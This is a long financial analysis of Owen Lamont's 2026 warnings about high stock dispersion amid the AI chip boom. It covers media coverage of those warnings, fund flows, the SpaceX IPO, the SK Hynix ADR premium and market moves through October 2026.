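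Petajisto calls the second part stock-specific, but his formula has only one factor, the market, so a boom across all memory makers also counts as stock-specific. He finds that this part explains about 90% of the variation in dispersion, but that does not mean news about individual companies explains that much.

The common cause may be a bubble. In his 2024 post on volatility, Lamont listed large factor moves among the things that increase in a bubble. He has also written that risky stocks generally rise the most while a bubble inflates, and safe stocks the least. The high-beta winners of April and May fit that description. They also fit a real boom in demand for AI hardware, because the same companies would gain the most from it.

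### The feared squeeze

High dispersion makes the job harder for active managers, who choose their own stocks but whose clients judge them against an index. Lamont gives the example of a manager who is measured against ACWI, can't bet on falling prices and owned neither Micron nor SK Hynix in May. If the fund otherwise matched the index, it returned about 4.3%, the average for the other stocks, and trailed the index by about 0.9% after one month.

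That is a lot in fund management. Petajisto sorted American mutual funds by how they were managed and compared them with their benchmarks from 1990 to 2009. The most successful group beat its benchmarks by 1.26% a year after fees. Leaving out two stocks for a month cost about 70% of that yearly advantage.

Lamont's worry is about what such managers do next. Many of them have a target for tracking error, which measures how much the difference between a fund's return and its benchmark's return varies over time. The process he fears has four steps:

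1. Dispersion rises, so the same differences between a fund and its benchmark lead to larger gaps in returns.
2. Managers reduce their tracking error by moving closer to the benchmark.
3. Those who own too little of the chip makers have to buy some, after the price has already risen.
4. Their purchases push the price up further, and the remaining managers fall further behind.

Lamont calls this "squeeze-like". People who had bet against GameStop also had to buy the stock because its price was rising, not because they liked the company.

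Rising prices make the problem worse even before anyone trades. Micron started May with a weight of 0.6%, and its return alone raised that to about 1.1% by the end of the month. A manager who owned no Micron shares saw the gap nearly double, and would have needed to buy some just to keep it from growing.

Lamont supports this argument by quoting Petajisto, who has good evidence for the second step. After a year of high dispersion, American funds on average held portfolios closer to their benchmarks. Each extra percentage point of average dispersion was associated with a fall of 0.8 to 1 percentage point in the share of the portfolio that differed from the benchmark. Market volatility, which might have been the real cause, had no clear effect once he took dispersion into account.

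But the estimate also suggests that the reaction by June 2026 was small. Petajisto used average dispersion over twelve months. If the other ten months were ordinary, April and May would have raised that average by about 1.3 points, and managers would have shifted only about 1% of their portfolios toward the index. The comparison is rough because he measured dispersion only among American stocks. A squeeze would become more plausible if dispersion stayed high for many months.

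The last step is a conjecture that Petajisto did not test. He suggested that managers who cut their positions might push prices away from companies' real worth, and that this was one possible reason stock pickers do badly when dispersion rises unexpectedly. The effect on Micron could also go the other way, because a manager who already owned a lot of the stock would reduce tracking error by selling some. A squeeze requires active managers as a group to own too little of the chip makers, and Lamont gives no figures on what they held.

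One fund shows how hard it is to recognise a squeeze from outside. Bloomberg's *Top Tech Fund Plans to Buy SK Hynix* (2026) reported on 1 June that an $8.3 billion technology fund at Janus Henderson planned to buy SK Hynix after the stock had risen 1,000% in a year. The fund had beaten 96% of its peers that year, so it was under little pressure to catch up, although the purchase could look like a manager giving in to a rising price. Its co-manager, Richard Clode, said the fund planned to buy because he expected SK Hynix to earn more when customers renewed their contracts at higher prices.

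Petajisto also found that stock pickers did well in the month after dispersion was high, especially if it then fell. Lamont mentions this only as something one might expect. Petajisto's explanation is that high dispersion leaves many stocks at the wrong price, so managers who bet on companies' real worth profit as the errors disappear, but lose if the errors grow first. An active manager in June 2026 therefore had reason to hope that the worst had passed in April and May. But S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) found that active funds had done worse when market breadth was low, meaning that few stocks shared in the gains, and presented this as a warning to funds trying to profit from high dispersion.

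### Reversal or persistence

High dispersion can mean that stock prices are moving away from what companies are worth or toward it. Lamont compares two cases. In December 1999 many technology stocks soared, and the gap between them and other stocks later closed when the bubble deflated. On 9 November 2020, when good news about a Covid vaccine came out, shares in Netflix and other companies that had profited from people staying at home fell, while shares in Disney and others that needed people to go out rose. Those moves continued over the following months.

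He uses the comparison to test whether the dispersion of 2026 came from speculation, as in 1999, or from real changes in companies' prospects, as in 2020. The winners should give back their gains if it was speculation, while the moves should continue if prospects really changed. The test measures the winners against other stocks, because a general fall in the market would leave the gaps between them open. Micron would have to fall by about 44% relative to the index to fully reverse its gain in May.

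The test is sensible, but Lamont sets no time limit, and the result can depend on when someone checks. Dispersion stayed high after December 1999 while the market kept rising to its peak in March 2000. Someone who checked at the end of February 2000 would have seen the moves continue and concluded that they were justified.

A reversal would not show whether the move was justified, either. Memory makers could lose half their value because a new factory opens early or AI companies cut their orders, and their price in May might still have been a reasonable estimate based on what investors knew then. A justified move also doesn't have to continue. If prices respond fully to good news at once, the gap should stay where it is, and further gains would suggest that investors had reacted too slowly at first.

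The moves of April and May 2026 are harder to classify than those of 9 November 2020, which took a day and had an obvious cause. The 2026 moves took two months, during which investors learned about contracts, prices and profits but also watched each other make money. In a later note for Acadian Asset Management, *Earnings-Day Volatility Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, Lamont wrote that investors should worry when a price moves without any news about the business, not when it moves because of such news. Micron's jump on 26 May falls in between, because it followed a bank's opinion about the company rather than an announcement by the company.

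Both explanations could be right, and Lamont himself writes that the dispersion might turn out to be "some unstable mixture of both". The vaccine news came only months before what he considers the bubble of 2021, and a lasting revaluation of some companies did not prevent wild speculation in others.

### What changed in Lamont's argument

In the note, Lamont no longer cited low dispersion as evidence against a bubble. "Well, dispersion isn't low anymore," he wrote, adding that anyone who sees data looking a lot like 1999 and 2000 has "got to be concerned".

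In the 2024 post, Lamont listed three features that he called necessary but not sufficient for a bubble. They were high valuation, high trading volume, and a third that covered both market volatility and dispersion. By that logic, high dispersion in 2026 removed an obstacle to calling the market a bubble but gave no positive reason to do so.

In June, however, he called dispersion "only a minor bubble symptom" and noted that it is not one of his Four Horsemen. That is hard to reconcile with calling it part of a necessary condition. The weaker description fits his practice better, since in January he based his verdict of no bubble on issuance and did not mention dispersion.

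Lamont's only forecast in the note was that dispersion would probably stay high for a while, which he based on daily returns in early June and an index of option prices. He did not say that there was a bubble, that prices were about to fall or that investors should sell. He gave no figures for trading volume, although his definition of a bubble requires heavy trading. He also did not discuss issuance, the one test for a bubble that the market had clearly not met in January, even though SpaceX was about to go public that week.

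## June 2026: how Fortune and investors received the warning

SpaceX began trading on Friday 12 June in the largest IPO in history. Fortune published Lichtenberg's article on Lamont's "season of chaos" note early that afternoon. Lamont had written the note before the listing and did not mention SpaceX in it.

### What Fortune changed

Fortune's headline described an economist who had said "no bubble" and had "just sounded the alarm". Anyone who read only the headline would think Lamont had changed his mind. In the article itself, Lichtenberg wrote that Lamont "resists rendering a verdict" and gave both of Lamont's possible explanations, speculation and a justified change in prices. He also quoted Lamont's remark from February that there was "not a bubble yet", which makes his shift in June look smaller.

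Much of the dramatic language was Lamont's own. His sentence about the season of chaos also mentions a "chamber of dispersion" and a "beast of volatility". The chart and three tables that follow it in the note make it read as a mock prophecy, but in a headline it reads as a forecast.

Lichtenberg reported most of the figures correctly and explained that chip stocks, not IPOs, had prompted the note. But his article differs from Lamont's two June notes in five places:

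| Subject | Lamont | Lichtenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the two months by dispersion | May third, April fourth | April third, May fourth |
| High earnings forecasts | "A red flag" | The clearest signal of a bubble |
| High dispersion | "Only a minor bubble symptom" | No such qualification |
| Option prices | Dispersion should stay high for a month | Volatility should stay high for a month |
| The squeeze on fund managers | A concern about forced buying | "Already real" |

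The swapped ranks are harmless. The second and third differences matter more because they present a red flag and a minor symptom as two strong signals. Lichtenberg had already made the mistake about earnings forecasts on 8 June.

The mix-up over option prices changes what traders seemed to expect because, as an endnote to the Acadian Asset Management note states, dispersion can be high even when the whole market is flat. Lichtenberg used "squeeze" to mean the 0.9% by which a manager who held neither Micron nor SK Hynix trailed the index in May, while Lamont meant the forced buying that might follow.

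### Reprints but no replies

Morningstar's Australian site reprinted the Acadian Asset Management note in full. Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter owned by Morningstar, also reprinted it in full on 17 June, so the two reprints may reflect one publisher's interest. Firstlinks' *Edition 667* (2026) introduced the note calmly, as a look at "something new and unusual in markets".

AdvisorAnalyst, a site for financial advisers, ran an unsigned summary of the Acadian Asset Management note. Its writer noted that Lamont "stops short of declaring a bubble" but was less careful elsewhere. The writer changed Lamont's "AI excitement" to "AI Mania" in the title and called the dispersion "a structural change, not noise", although Lamont had left open whether it would last. The writer also claimed that managers who "simply underweighted" the two chip makers trailed the index by 0.9 points in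 May. That was the shortfall for a manager who owned neither, and one who held them at half their index weight would have trailed by about half as much.

No named investor or economist appears to have replied publicly to the note that month. The silence doesn't show whether professionals agreed with Lamont, disagreed or never read the note.

The same edition of Firstlinks contains an article by the Australian fund manager Roger Montgomery on AI's "four horsemen", but he doesn't mention Lamont, and his horsemen are the biblical ones. Montgomery worried that companies would cut their spending on AI tools. Uber, for example, had used up its AI budget for the year in four months, and its chief operating officer could not link the spending to more useful features for customers. This is a warning about overbuilding, which Lamont keeps separate from overpriced shares.

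### Acadian's interest

Acadian is an active manager, and Lamont disclosed in an endnote that he or the firm might hold shares in the companies he named. The Australian reprints kept this endnote. Lichtenberg gave Lamont's job title but left out the disclosure.

The endnote doesn't show whether Acadian owned Micron or SK Hynix in May. Large managers report their holdings of US-listed shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. Those reports cover Micron but leave out short positions and trades opened and closed within the quarter.

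It is also hard to tell which way Acadian's financial interest would have biased Lamont. If Acadian owned a lot of Micron, he was casting doubt on his own firm's investment. If it owned none, its global funds had probably just underperformed the index, and a note on how extraordinary May had been would help explain that to clients. His figures come from published index data that other firms can check, so the interest is a better reason to ask why he chose this subject than to doubt his numbers.

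### Dimon, Dalio and Covello

Under the heading "Widespread unease", Lichtenberg set Lamont's note beside remarks by Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the investor Ray Dalio and James Covello of Goldman Sachs. Dimon spoke on 27 May, Covello on 2 June and Dalio on 3 June, all before the note came out, and none of them was responding to Lamont.

Lichtenberg had also used the same remarks in his 8 June article. Fortune's *Bubbles* page lists his separate articles about Dimon on 4 June and Covello on 5 June. A regular reader could easily have mistaken this repetition for a growing consensus.

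The three men were also talking about different things. Dimon described the mood among dealmakers. After comparing it with four earlier peaks, he added, "That doesn't give me comfort," Fortune (2026) reported. Two days later he told CNBC that exuberance "can go on for a long time, and it's not bad", according to the Miami Herald. He also pointed to the rise of Micron, one of Lamont's two chip makers, to a value of $1 trillion. Bankers benefit from high markets, which is a reason to take Dimon's caution more seriously.

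Dalio relies on indicators of sentiment, valuation and how concentrated the market is in a few companies. He distinguishes the growth of a bubble from its bursting, which he expects when investors have to sell assets to pay debts or taxes. He considers a high reading a poor guide to when prices will fall.

Covello complained that companies were not making money from AI, which is a point about spending and not directly about share prices. His colleague George Lee, on the same podcast, was more hopeful about the long run. Lee expected worldwide spending on AI infrastructure to reach $7 trillion to $8 trillion, and thought this spending could pay off only if AI created a lot of new economic activity instead of just taking profits from existing businesses. Lichtenberg included Lee on 8 June but not on 12 June.

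The remarks that Lichtenberg quoted show that other prominent people were uneasy, but none concerned dispersion, so they don't test Lamont's finding. Two weeks later, Fortune's *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) reported a forecast that the boom would end in a "blow-off phase" of rising prices.

### What fund managers said and did

Bank of America's monthly survey of professional investors ran from 5 to 11 June, at about the time Lamont published, so it captures the fall in chip stocks but not any reaction to Fortune's article. Dew (2026), in *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers*, reported 198 respondents, while Baxter (2026), in *Why fund managers are still bullish*, reported 172. The smaller figure is probably the number who answered the global questions.

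The share of managers who called an AI bubble the biggest "tail risk" (an unlikely but very damaging event) rose from 5% in April to 11% in May and 28% in June, but more managers in June (34%) chose a second wave of inflation. In the same survey, 56% said AI stocks were in a "boom" and 21% said "euphoria", which the survey defined as a danger zone for prices relative to value. In November 2025, 53% had said AI stocks were in a bubble. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the June answers don't suggest that most managers thought AI stocks had become dangerously expensive.

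Fund managers did sell a little. In the survey, the percentage of managers holding more shares than their benchmark, minus the percentage holding fewer, fell from 50% to 38% in a month. The same measure for technology shares fell from 33% to 26%, and average cash holdings rose from 3.9% to 4.1%. Bank of America concluded that the survey did not signal a major market top, as investingLive (2026) reported, and Baxter quoted its view that managers had "taken summer chips off the table".

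The survey also offers some evidence against the squeeze that Lamont feared. A record 80% of managers said that owning semiconductor stocks was the most crowded trade in the market. If so many investors already owned chip makers, and more managers were overweight in technology than underweight, managers as a group would be less likely to have to rush to buy. The evidence is indirect, because the survey doesn't cover Micron or SK Hynix separately. A crowded trade also carries the opposite risk, that many owners will try to sell at once.

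### Record money into technology funds

Ordinary fund investors soon returned to US stocks. In the week to 10 June, which included the sell-off, they took $12.57 billion out of US stock funds but put $4.39 billion into technology funds (Dogra, 2026, *U.S. equity funds record first weekly outflow in three weeks*). The following week, when Fortune's article appeared, US stock funds took in $38.37 billion, the most since November 2024. Technology funds received a record $21.46 billion of that (Dogra, 2026, *U.S. equity fund inflows surge on Iran deal*). Funds that buy large companies in general lost $6.55 billion, so investors were choosing technology in particular.

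EPFR, another provider of fund data, recorded a much larger inflow that week. *US Stocks Attract Record Inflows To Tech Sector* (Ranasinghe, 2026) put EPFR's figure for US stock funds at $119.2 billion, an all-time record. The two providers track different funds, so the direction of the flows is more reliable than the amount. *Global Navigator* (Brandt and Longbottom, 2026) reported that the semiconductor funds EPFR tracks had set a record for the second week running.

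Lamont's warning evidently did not stop people from buying the kind of stocks he had written about. But the figures can't show whether it had a small effect, because there was much bigger news that week, when the United States and Iran signed an interim deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and SpaceX went public. Purchases of stock funds worldwide then fell by 86% to $7.51 billion in the week to 24 June, partly because investors worried about technology companies' borrowing, according to Reuters' *Tech weakness sends weekly global equity fund inflows sharply lower*.

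These flows are weak evidence for Lamont's test of inflows, because a record week may only mean that existing investors moved their savings. A new fund, the Roundhill Memory ETF (DRAM), is stronger evidence. It took in nearly $20 billion in its first three months, according to Morningstar's *7 Charts on US Fund Flows in June*. That was more than three times as much as the next most popular semiconductor fund. But if the fund had put all its money into Micron and SK Hynix, each worth about $1 trillion, it would have owned only about 1% of them. Its inflows are a sign of how keen investors were, but can explain little of the rise in the two share prices.

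### SpaceX goes public

SpaceX sold shares in its IPO at $135, and they closed the first day at $160.75, a gain of 19%. It raised $86 billion, including proceeds from extra shares that its banks could sell if demand was strong, according to Tully (2026), in *The $17 billion mistake hidden inside SpaceX’s blockbuster IPO*. The offer price valued SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion, so it sold a little less than 5% of the company. By the close it was worth about $2 trillion, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. On 18 June the shares reached $185, and the company was worth $2.44 trillion.

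Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who keeps records of IPOs, told Tully that the first-day gain of 19% matched the average of recent decades. Lamont's January list of signs of a full-blown bubble included many new stocks doubling on their first day.

SpaceX's share price was more unusual. David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs estimated that the company would need $1.1 trillion of revenue in 2035 to give buyers at $135 a decent return. That would require revenue to grow by about 50% a year for ten years.

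The evidence is mixed on whether the listing counts as smart money selling overpriced shares. SpaceX needed cash. Over five quarters it had spent $31 billion on equipment and buildings, four times what its operations brought in, and it had already committed $62.6 billion of the IPO money to other parties. Owners who thought the shares absurdly expensive might also have sold more than 5%. But four days after the listing, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding agent, for $60 billion of its own stock, about 70% as much as it sold in the IPO. Tully noted that shares that look highly inflated are a useful currency for takeovers, and Lamont makes the same argument about why companies issue stock.

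### The argument over share supply

The day before SpaceX's debut, the Federal Reserve reported that $389 billion of new stock had reached the market in the first quarter. In records going back to 1996, only early 2021 was higher and only the first quarter of 2000 came close, according to Axios' *SpaceX's arrival heralds a wave of new stock*. Both fall within periods that Lamont calls bubbles. But the US market was worth far less in 2000, so the same dollar amount was a much larger share of it.

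Bob Elliott of the asset manager Unlimited Funds saw one of the biggest shifts in the supply of shares "in some time", because buybacks were slowing while share sales surged. EPFR noted that Alphabet, for years a large buyer of its own stock, had announced plans to sell up to $80 billion of new shares to pay for AI. Goldman Sachs responded to such worries by saying that record share sales would "not derail the bull market in 2026", since they were modest relative to the market's size. Goldman had an interest in reassuring investors because it was one of the lead advisers on the SpaceX listing.

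Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations also thought the fears were exaggerated. In *SpaceX Goes Public + What IPOs Tell Us About Capital Markets*, a podcast recorded before the listing, she and Mallaby discussed a Goldman estimate that companies would buy back around $1.5 trillion of stock in 2026. Patterson concluded that new shares and buybacks together were "almost a wash".

Whether that is right depends on which figure for new shares one uses. Goldman had forecast $675 billion of share sales for the whole year, which would mean companies bought back more than twice as much stock as they sold. If sales continued at the Federal Reserve's first-quarter figure of $389 billion, they would reach $1.56 trillion for the year and roughly cancel the buybacks. The two sources must be counting different things, because the Federal Reserve's figure for one quarter is already more than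 half of Goldman's forecast for the year.

Elliott and Patterson could both be right, because it would still be a big change if companies issued as much stock as they removed. In January, by Lamont's figures, companies were still removing a net total of about $500 billion of stock from the market each year. If that fell to zero, the market would lose one of its steadiest buyers, which is what worried Elliott.

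Patterson responded more convincingly to the common fear that index funds would force SpaceX stock on ordinary savers. The S&P 500 admits only profitable companies that have been listed for a year, and SpaceX had lost almost $5 billion in 2025, so it could not join before about the middle of 2027. Investors have about $20 trillion in funds that track the S&P 500 or use it as a benchmark, compared with about $1.4 trillion for the Nasdaq 100, which SpaceX could join after 15 trading days.

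All these estimates count only the money companies raise, so SpaceX adds far less to them than to Lamont's measure, which uses its full market value.

### Lamont compares SpaceX with 1791

Fortune published Lamont's own article about SpaceX on 2 July. *America’s 250th birthday has Elon Musk and a record IPO* (Lamont, 2026) compared the company's listing with the 4 July 1791 share sale of the Bank of the United States, which Alexander Hamilton had championed. In both cases, investors applied for more shares than were available. The price of the bank's "scrip" soared until August and then collapsed, and a financial panic followed in 1792.

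The scrip worked like a deposit. A buyer paid $25 upfront for a $400 share and owed the other $375 over two years. By August the scrip cost $200, eight times its original price, but the full price of a share, including the money still owed, had risen only 44%, from $400 to $575. SpaceX's shares had risen 37% above their offer price by 18 June.

Lamont compares this borrowing to at least 11 leveraged funds, launched right after the IPO, that multiply the daily moves of SpaceX's shares. The comparison is loose, because everyone who bought scrip in 1791 put down only a sixteenth of the price, while SpaceX's buyers paid in full unless they borrowed or chose one of these funds.

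He wrote that he was not predicting a "Panic of 2027", but that anyone who was reminded of 2026 by 1791 had "got to be concerned", the words he had used about dispersion in June. He had begun the article by asking whether the excitement over SpaceX meant there was a stock market bubble, and he still did not answer yes or no.

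## July to October 2026: what markets did after the warning

The chaos Lamont had warned of showed up in individual stocks but hardly in the S&P 500. Ehsan (2026), in *Micron Just Closed Below $800 for the First Time Since July*, reports that Micron fell 39% in less than five weeks, from a record close of $1,213.56 on 25 June to $739.00 on 29 July, and then gained 18% in a day. The S&P 500 ended October up about 11% for the year, roughly where it had stood just before the fall of 5 June.

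### A calm index of volatile stocks

Lamont had already asked in May whether the market was too calm for a time of war, in *The excess tranquility puzzle* (2026). He returned to the subject in early August in *The frenzied serenity of the stock market* (2026), where he compares the market to a duck that looks calm above the water while paddling madly below. Intel and Sandisk had each doubled in a single month, yet the volatility of the S&P 500 was unremarkable. The two facts fit together because of an identity, a relationship that holds by arithmetic whatever investors do:

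Market variance = average variance of individual stocks − dispersion²

Variance is volatility squared, and larger companies count for more in the average. If one of two equally sized companies gains 10% and the other loses 10%, the average squared return and squared dispersion are both 100, leaving an index return of zero. If both gain 10%, dispersion is zero and the index also gains 10%.

Cboe, an American options exchange, publishes an index for each of the three terms. It works them out from option prices, since options cost more when traders expect larger moves. VIX is the expected volatility of the S&P 500 over the next month, VIXEQ is the expected volatility of its individual stocks, and DSPX is the expected dispersion among them:

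VIX² = VIXEQ² − DSPX²

Suppose VIX is 16 and VIXEQ is 50. DSPX is then √(50² − 16²), or about 47. The readings are annual percentages, so a VIX of 16 corresponds to a typical daily move of about 1% for the index, and a VIXEQ of 50 to about 3% for a single stock. The index moves less because most of the stocks' moves cancel each other out.

In early August, VIX was around its average, but VIXEQ was above the 97th percentile of its history since June 2014, and DSPX was above the 99th. Lamont's only forecast in June, that dispersion would stay high for a while, had come true.

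A fourth Cboe index, COR1M, measures how closely traders expect large stocks to move together. It stood at about 8%, against an average of 37% since 2006. Correlation roughly equals VIX² divided by VIXEQ², which gives 10% in the example above. The next table keeps VIXEQ at 50 and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation | VIX | DSPX | When correlation was near this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 47 | Early August 2026 |
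| 37% | 30 | 40 | Average since 2006 |
| 87% | 47 | 18 | March 2020 |

The individual stocks are equally volatile in all three rows. A return to average correlation would nearly double the volatility of the index even if no stock became more volatile. The calm in August therefore depended on stocks continuing to move in different directions. In a crisis they usually move together, as in October 2008, when COR1M reached 97%.

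Lamont acknowledges that these figures have limits. Cboe uses the identity to define DSPX, so a high DSPX adds no information beyond VIX and VIXEQ. VIXEQ leaves out stocks whose options trade too little, and COR1M covers only 50 companies. DSPX data start in 2014 and COR1M data in 2006, so neither percentile compares August 2026 with the dot-com bubble. For that comparison, Lamont still had to rely on the monthly returns in his June note.

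### Why stocks moved apart

Lamont gives two explanations for rising dispersion, one rational and one based on sentiment. In the rational explanation, news about AI changes companies' prospects in different ways, and prices respond correctly. He cites work by two Acadian colleagues, Ram Thirukkonda and Mark Roemer, on how strongly stocks had reacted to earnings news in 2026. In the sentiment explanation, AI mania raises dispersion by making some stocks too expensive and others too cheap.

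For the second explanation, he quotes the economist John Campbell and three co-authors, who found that periods of high volatility in individual stocks often begin when prices are high and small investors are trading heavily. The volatility lasts through the corrections that follow. If they are right, high dispersion doesn't help predict when a bubble will end, since it is present both while prices rise and while they fall.

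He rejects a third explanation, that index funds were distorting prices. Index funds use new money to buy every stock in the index at once, so large flows should make stocks move together. Instead, the correlation between stocks was near the bottom of its range.

The argument works against broad index funds, but other funds buy one stock or one industry. The technology funds that took in record sums in June could have made chip makers' shares move differently from the rest of the market. Broad funds can also move a single stock's price when it joins their index. Four index providers added SpaceX within 25 days of its listing, according to Roytburg (2026), in *A billion SpaceX shares unlock Thursday*, and JPMorgan estimated that the Nasdaq's decision alone moved $4 billion of the shares into index funds. Traders had started to position themselves in June. Two teams at the hedge fund Millennium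 earned about $3.6 billion that month by trading ahead of such index changes.

Low correlation lets diversification remove more risk for someone who holds the whole index, but an investor can own several indices and still depend on the same few companies. Gerut (2026), in *A new group of stocks is transforming global equities markets*, reported that memory makers and their suppliers were behind strong returns in emerging markets, in Japan and among small companies. An emerging-markets index had returned 43.5% in a year, mostly because of Samsung, SK Hynix and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

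Lamont also warns that low correlation has preceded disappointing stock market returns, citing a 2010 study by Joshua Pollet and Mungo Wilson. He also observes that dispersion peaked in December 1999, close to the top of the market.

Weak returns could follow low correlation even if prices were right. If an index is safer when its stocks move independently, investors may accept a lower return for holding it, just as they accept a lower return on a government bond than on a share. The finding is a reason to expect lower returns from US stocks after August 2026, but it is consistent with both a bubble and a market in which investors see little risk. Lamont doesn't estimate how low the returns should be or when they should arrive.

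### One company with two prices

SK Hynix gave Lamont an example of a price gap that ordinary news about profits could not explain. On 10 July the company listed on the Nasdaq by selling American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that represent shares in a foreign company, with ten ADRs to one Korean share. The sale raised about $27 billion, more than any foreign company had raised from a share sale in the United States. Lamont wrote in *Hynix Hijinks* (2026) that by 14 July the ADRs cost 49% more than the Korean shares they represented.

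Both securities are claims on the same profits. Even someone wildly optimistic about AI should prefer the Korean shares, because the same money buys 49% more of the company. Lamont says he doesn't know whether the New York price was too high or the Seoul price too low, only that they should be equal. Two of his comparisons suggest that the New York price was the unusual one. SK Hynix also has a certificate that trades in Frankfurt, and its price was in line with Seoul's. The ADRs of two Korean financial groups, KB and Shinhan, had premiums of around zero.

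Traders would normally close such a gap by buying Korean shares, converting them into ADRs and selling the ADRs in New York. South Korea's securities depository ruled this out on 23 July. 赵's *转换额度耗尽！SK海力士ADR套利窗口关闭，此前价差一度高达51%* reports that the depository had capped the ADRs at 2.5% of the company's shares, and that the July sale had used up the allowance. Holders could still exchange ADRs for Korean shares, but they had little reason to swap the more expensive security for the cheaper one.

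Traders could also bet that the gap would close without converting anything. Lamont thought selling the ADRs short was neither hard nor expensive. Suppose a trader sells $149 of borrowed ADRs, buys $100 of Korean shares, and the Korean price doesn't change. If the premium disappears, the trader gains $49. But in March 2000 the ADRs of the Indian software company Infosys reached a premium of 136%. If SK Hynix's premium rose that high, the ADRs would cost $236. The trader would be down $87 and might run out of money to keep the bet open.

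Large daily moves made that risk worse. Lamont put the annual volatility of the Korean shares above 100% and that of the ADRs above 200%, or typical daily moves of about 6% and 13%. He suspected that leveraged funds devoted to this one stock partly caused the swings in Korea.

Some buyers had understandable reasons. Small American investors might not know that the Korean shares existed, and some institutions may buy only securities with a US listing. Lamont could not understand why Koreans had bought $500 million of the ADRs by 17 July when they could have bought the cheaper shares at home. Lee (2026) reported in *Koreans can buy SK hynix shares at home* that analysts also saw little economic reason for it, and that small investors were betting that the US price would rise further.

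Lamont had "no idea" whether the gap would last days or decades. The gap shrank to about 33% by 22 July and then widened again. On 13 November the ADRs closed at $132, while the Korean shares closed at the equivalent of about $90 per ADR (方, 2026, *SK海力士美股ADR溢價衝上48% 對沖基金大舉進場套利*). The premium was about 48%, almost the same as on 14 July. By then hedge funds were betting that the gap would narrow. Tej Johar, a hedge fund manager at Trium Capital, argued that large investors would find it hard to justify paying 48% more for an identical asset.

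SK Hynix could profit from the gap by selling more ADRs and buying back Korean shares, as Lamont advised. TSMC sold more ADRs in June 2000, when its premium was around 40%. *美 50% 비싼 SK하이닉스···ADR 프리미엄 언제까지* (노, 2026) described both steps in mid-October as remedies under discussion. The conversion limit was still full on 10 November, according to 이데일리's *SK하이닉스 ADR 美서 49% 비싼데…본주 바꿔 팔 수 없는 이유* (2026). SK Hynix had sold its ADRs before the premium appeared, for only slightly more than the Korean price. Like GameStop in 2021, it was best placed to exploit a strange price but did so only in part.

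The case is strong evidence that investors can misprice an AI stock by half its price, but weaker evidence about the US market as a whole, because the ADRs represent a fortieth of one company. A premium can also occur without a bubble. TSMC's ADRs, which have a similar restriction on conversion, traded at an average premium of 12.6% over the past five years, including the 2022 slump.

Lamont thought a rush of foreign companies to list in New York would be a better warning sign, since earlier rushes came around 2000 and 2021 and research links them to low US returns. Samsung and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia were reportedly considering New York listings, but Lamont had seen no rush. He compared SK Hynix's share sale with SpaceX's, as both were huge and other companies had not yet followed.

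### Panic season

In August, Lamont gave a different kind of warning, based on his observation that financial disasters tend to come between August and October. His examples run from the panics of 1857, 1873 and 1907 to the crash of October 1987 and the failure of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. In the nineteenth century, western banks withdrew money from the East at that time of year to pay for the harvest. Lamont blames summer holidays for the modern pattern. With many traders away, there are fewer buyers for a large sale, so a shock moves prices further.

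Lamont roughly estimated the chance of an "epic disaster" at 10% in those three months and 2% in the other nine, which makes a disaster about fifteen times as likely per month in the season as outside it. He made the estimate in July 2025 and, when Lichtenberg (2025) first reported it, was no more worried than in any other year. Lichtenberg (2026) updated the article on 30 August 2026 under the same title, *Top economist says it's 'panic season' in markets and it's your fault*, and wrote that the old warning now read like "a live diagnosis".

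That goes further than the argument supports. The odds are the same every year, so they don't depend on AI or on how expensive stocks are. They are also hard to test. If the chance is 10% a year, the probability of two quiet seasons in a row is 81%, and Lamont himself said that the absence of a disaster in 2025 and so far in 2026 was about what one would expect. His list of autumn crises leaves out the crash of March 2020. The argument adds to his June note a reason why a shock might do more damage at one time of year than another.

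The same article contains better evidence of turmoil, from Lamont's column "Crazy days in the stock market". On 30 July Microsoft gained $450 billion in value, by his measure 1.04 times the value of all taxable property in Houston. Apple lost $360 billion the next day. Daily dispersion that week was the third highest since 2015, behind the vaccine news of November 2020 and the day in January 2025 when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek alarmed investors. Lamont told Fortune that some hedge funds trading with borrowed money had lost tens of billions of dollars, and called it a "crisis-like mechanism on a small scale". Yet after a record on 13 August, the S&P 500 went more than two weeks without moving 1% in a day.

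### From the July losses to the October falls

Fears that the AI boom was near its peak surfaced in Seoul on 13 July. SK Hynix shares lost 15% that day, Lee (2026) reported in *SK hynix ADRs to follow Seoul-listed shares as premium narrows*, and the Kospi, South Korea's main index, fell below 7,000. AI stocks also fell sharply in the United States. They recovered part of the loss on 30 July, when Microsoft showed signs that its AI spending was turning into profits, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 7/30/2026* (2026).

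SpaceX's share price did not recover. It fell 9% on 5 August, and Roytburg wrote that the company had lost half its value since the IPO. Her other figures suggest a smaller loss. She wrote that almost a billion shares, worth around $100 billion, were about to become available for sale, which puts the price at a little over $100. That is roughly a quarter below the IPO price of $135 and over 40% below the price on 18 June.

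In September oil and interest rates mattered more than AI. Brent crude cost $95.63 on 2 September and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds was 4.78%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/2/2026* (2026). Stocks tended to rise when oil fell. The S&P 500 set another record on 6 October, as Altoona Mirror's *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive* (2026) shows, and then fell for three weeks in a row. These were the worst days:

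| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | What worried investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | −1.1% | −2.2% | Debts of AI companies, oil, inflation |
| 22 October | −1.2% | −2.6% | AI stocks |
| 30 October | −1.8% | −2.9% | AI spending, high interest rates |

The first of these falls began when investors feared that companies that had borrowed to build data centres would not earn profits in time to repay the loans, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% that day and about 25% in five trading days, and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%. Oil prices also rose more than 3%, and reports earlier in the week had shown that inflation was spreading beyond energy.

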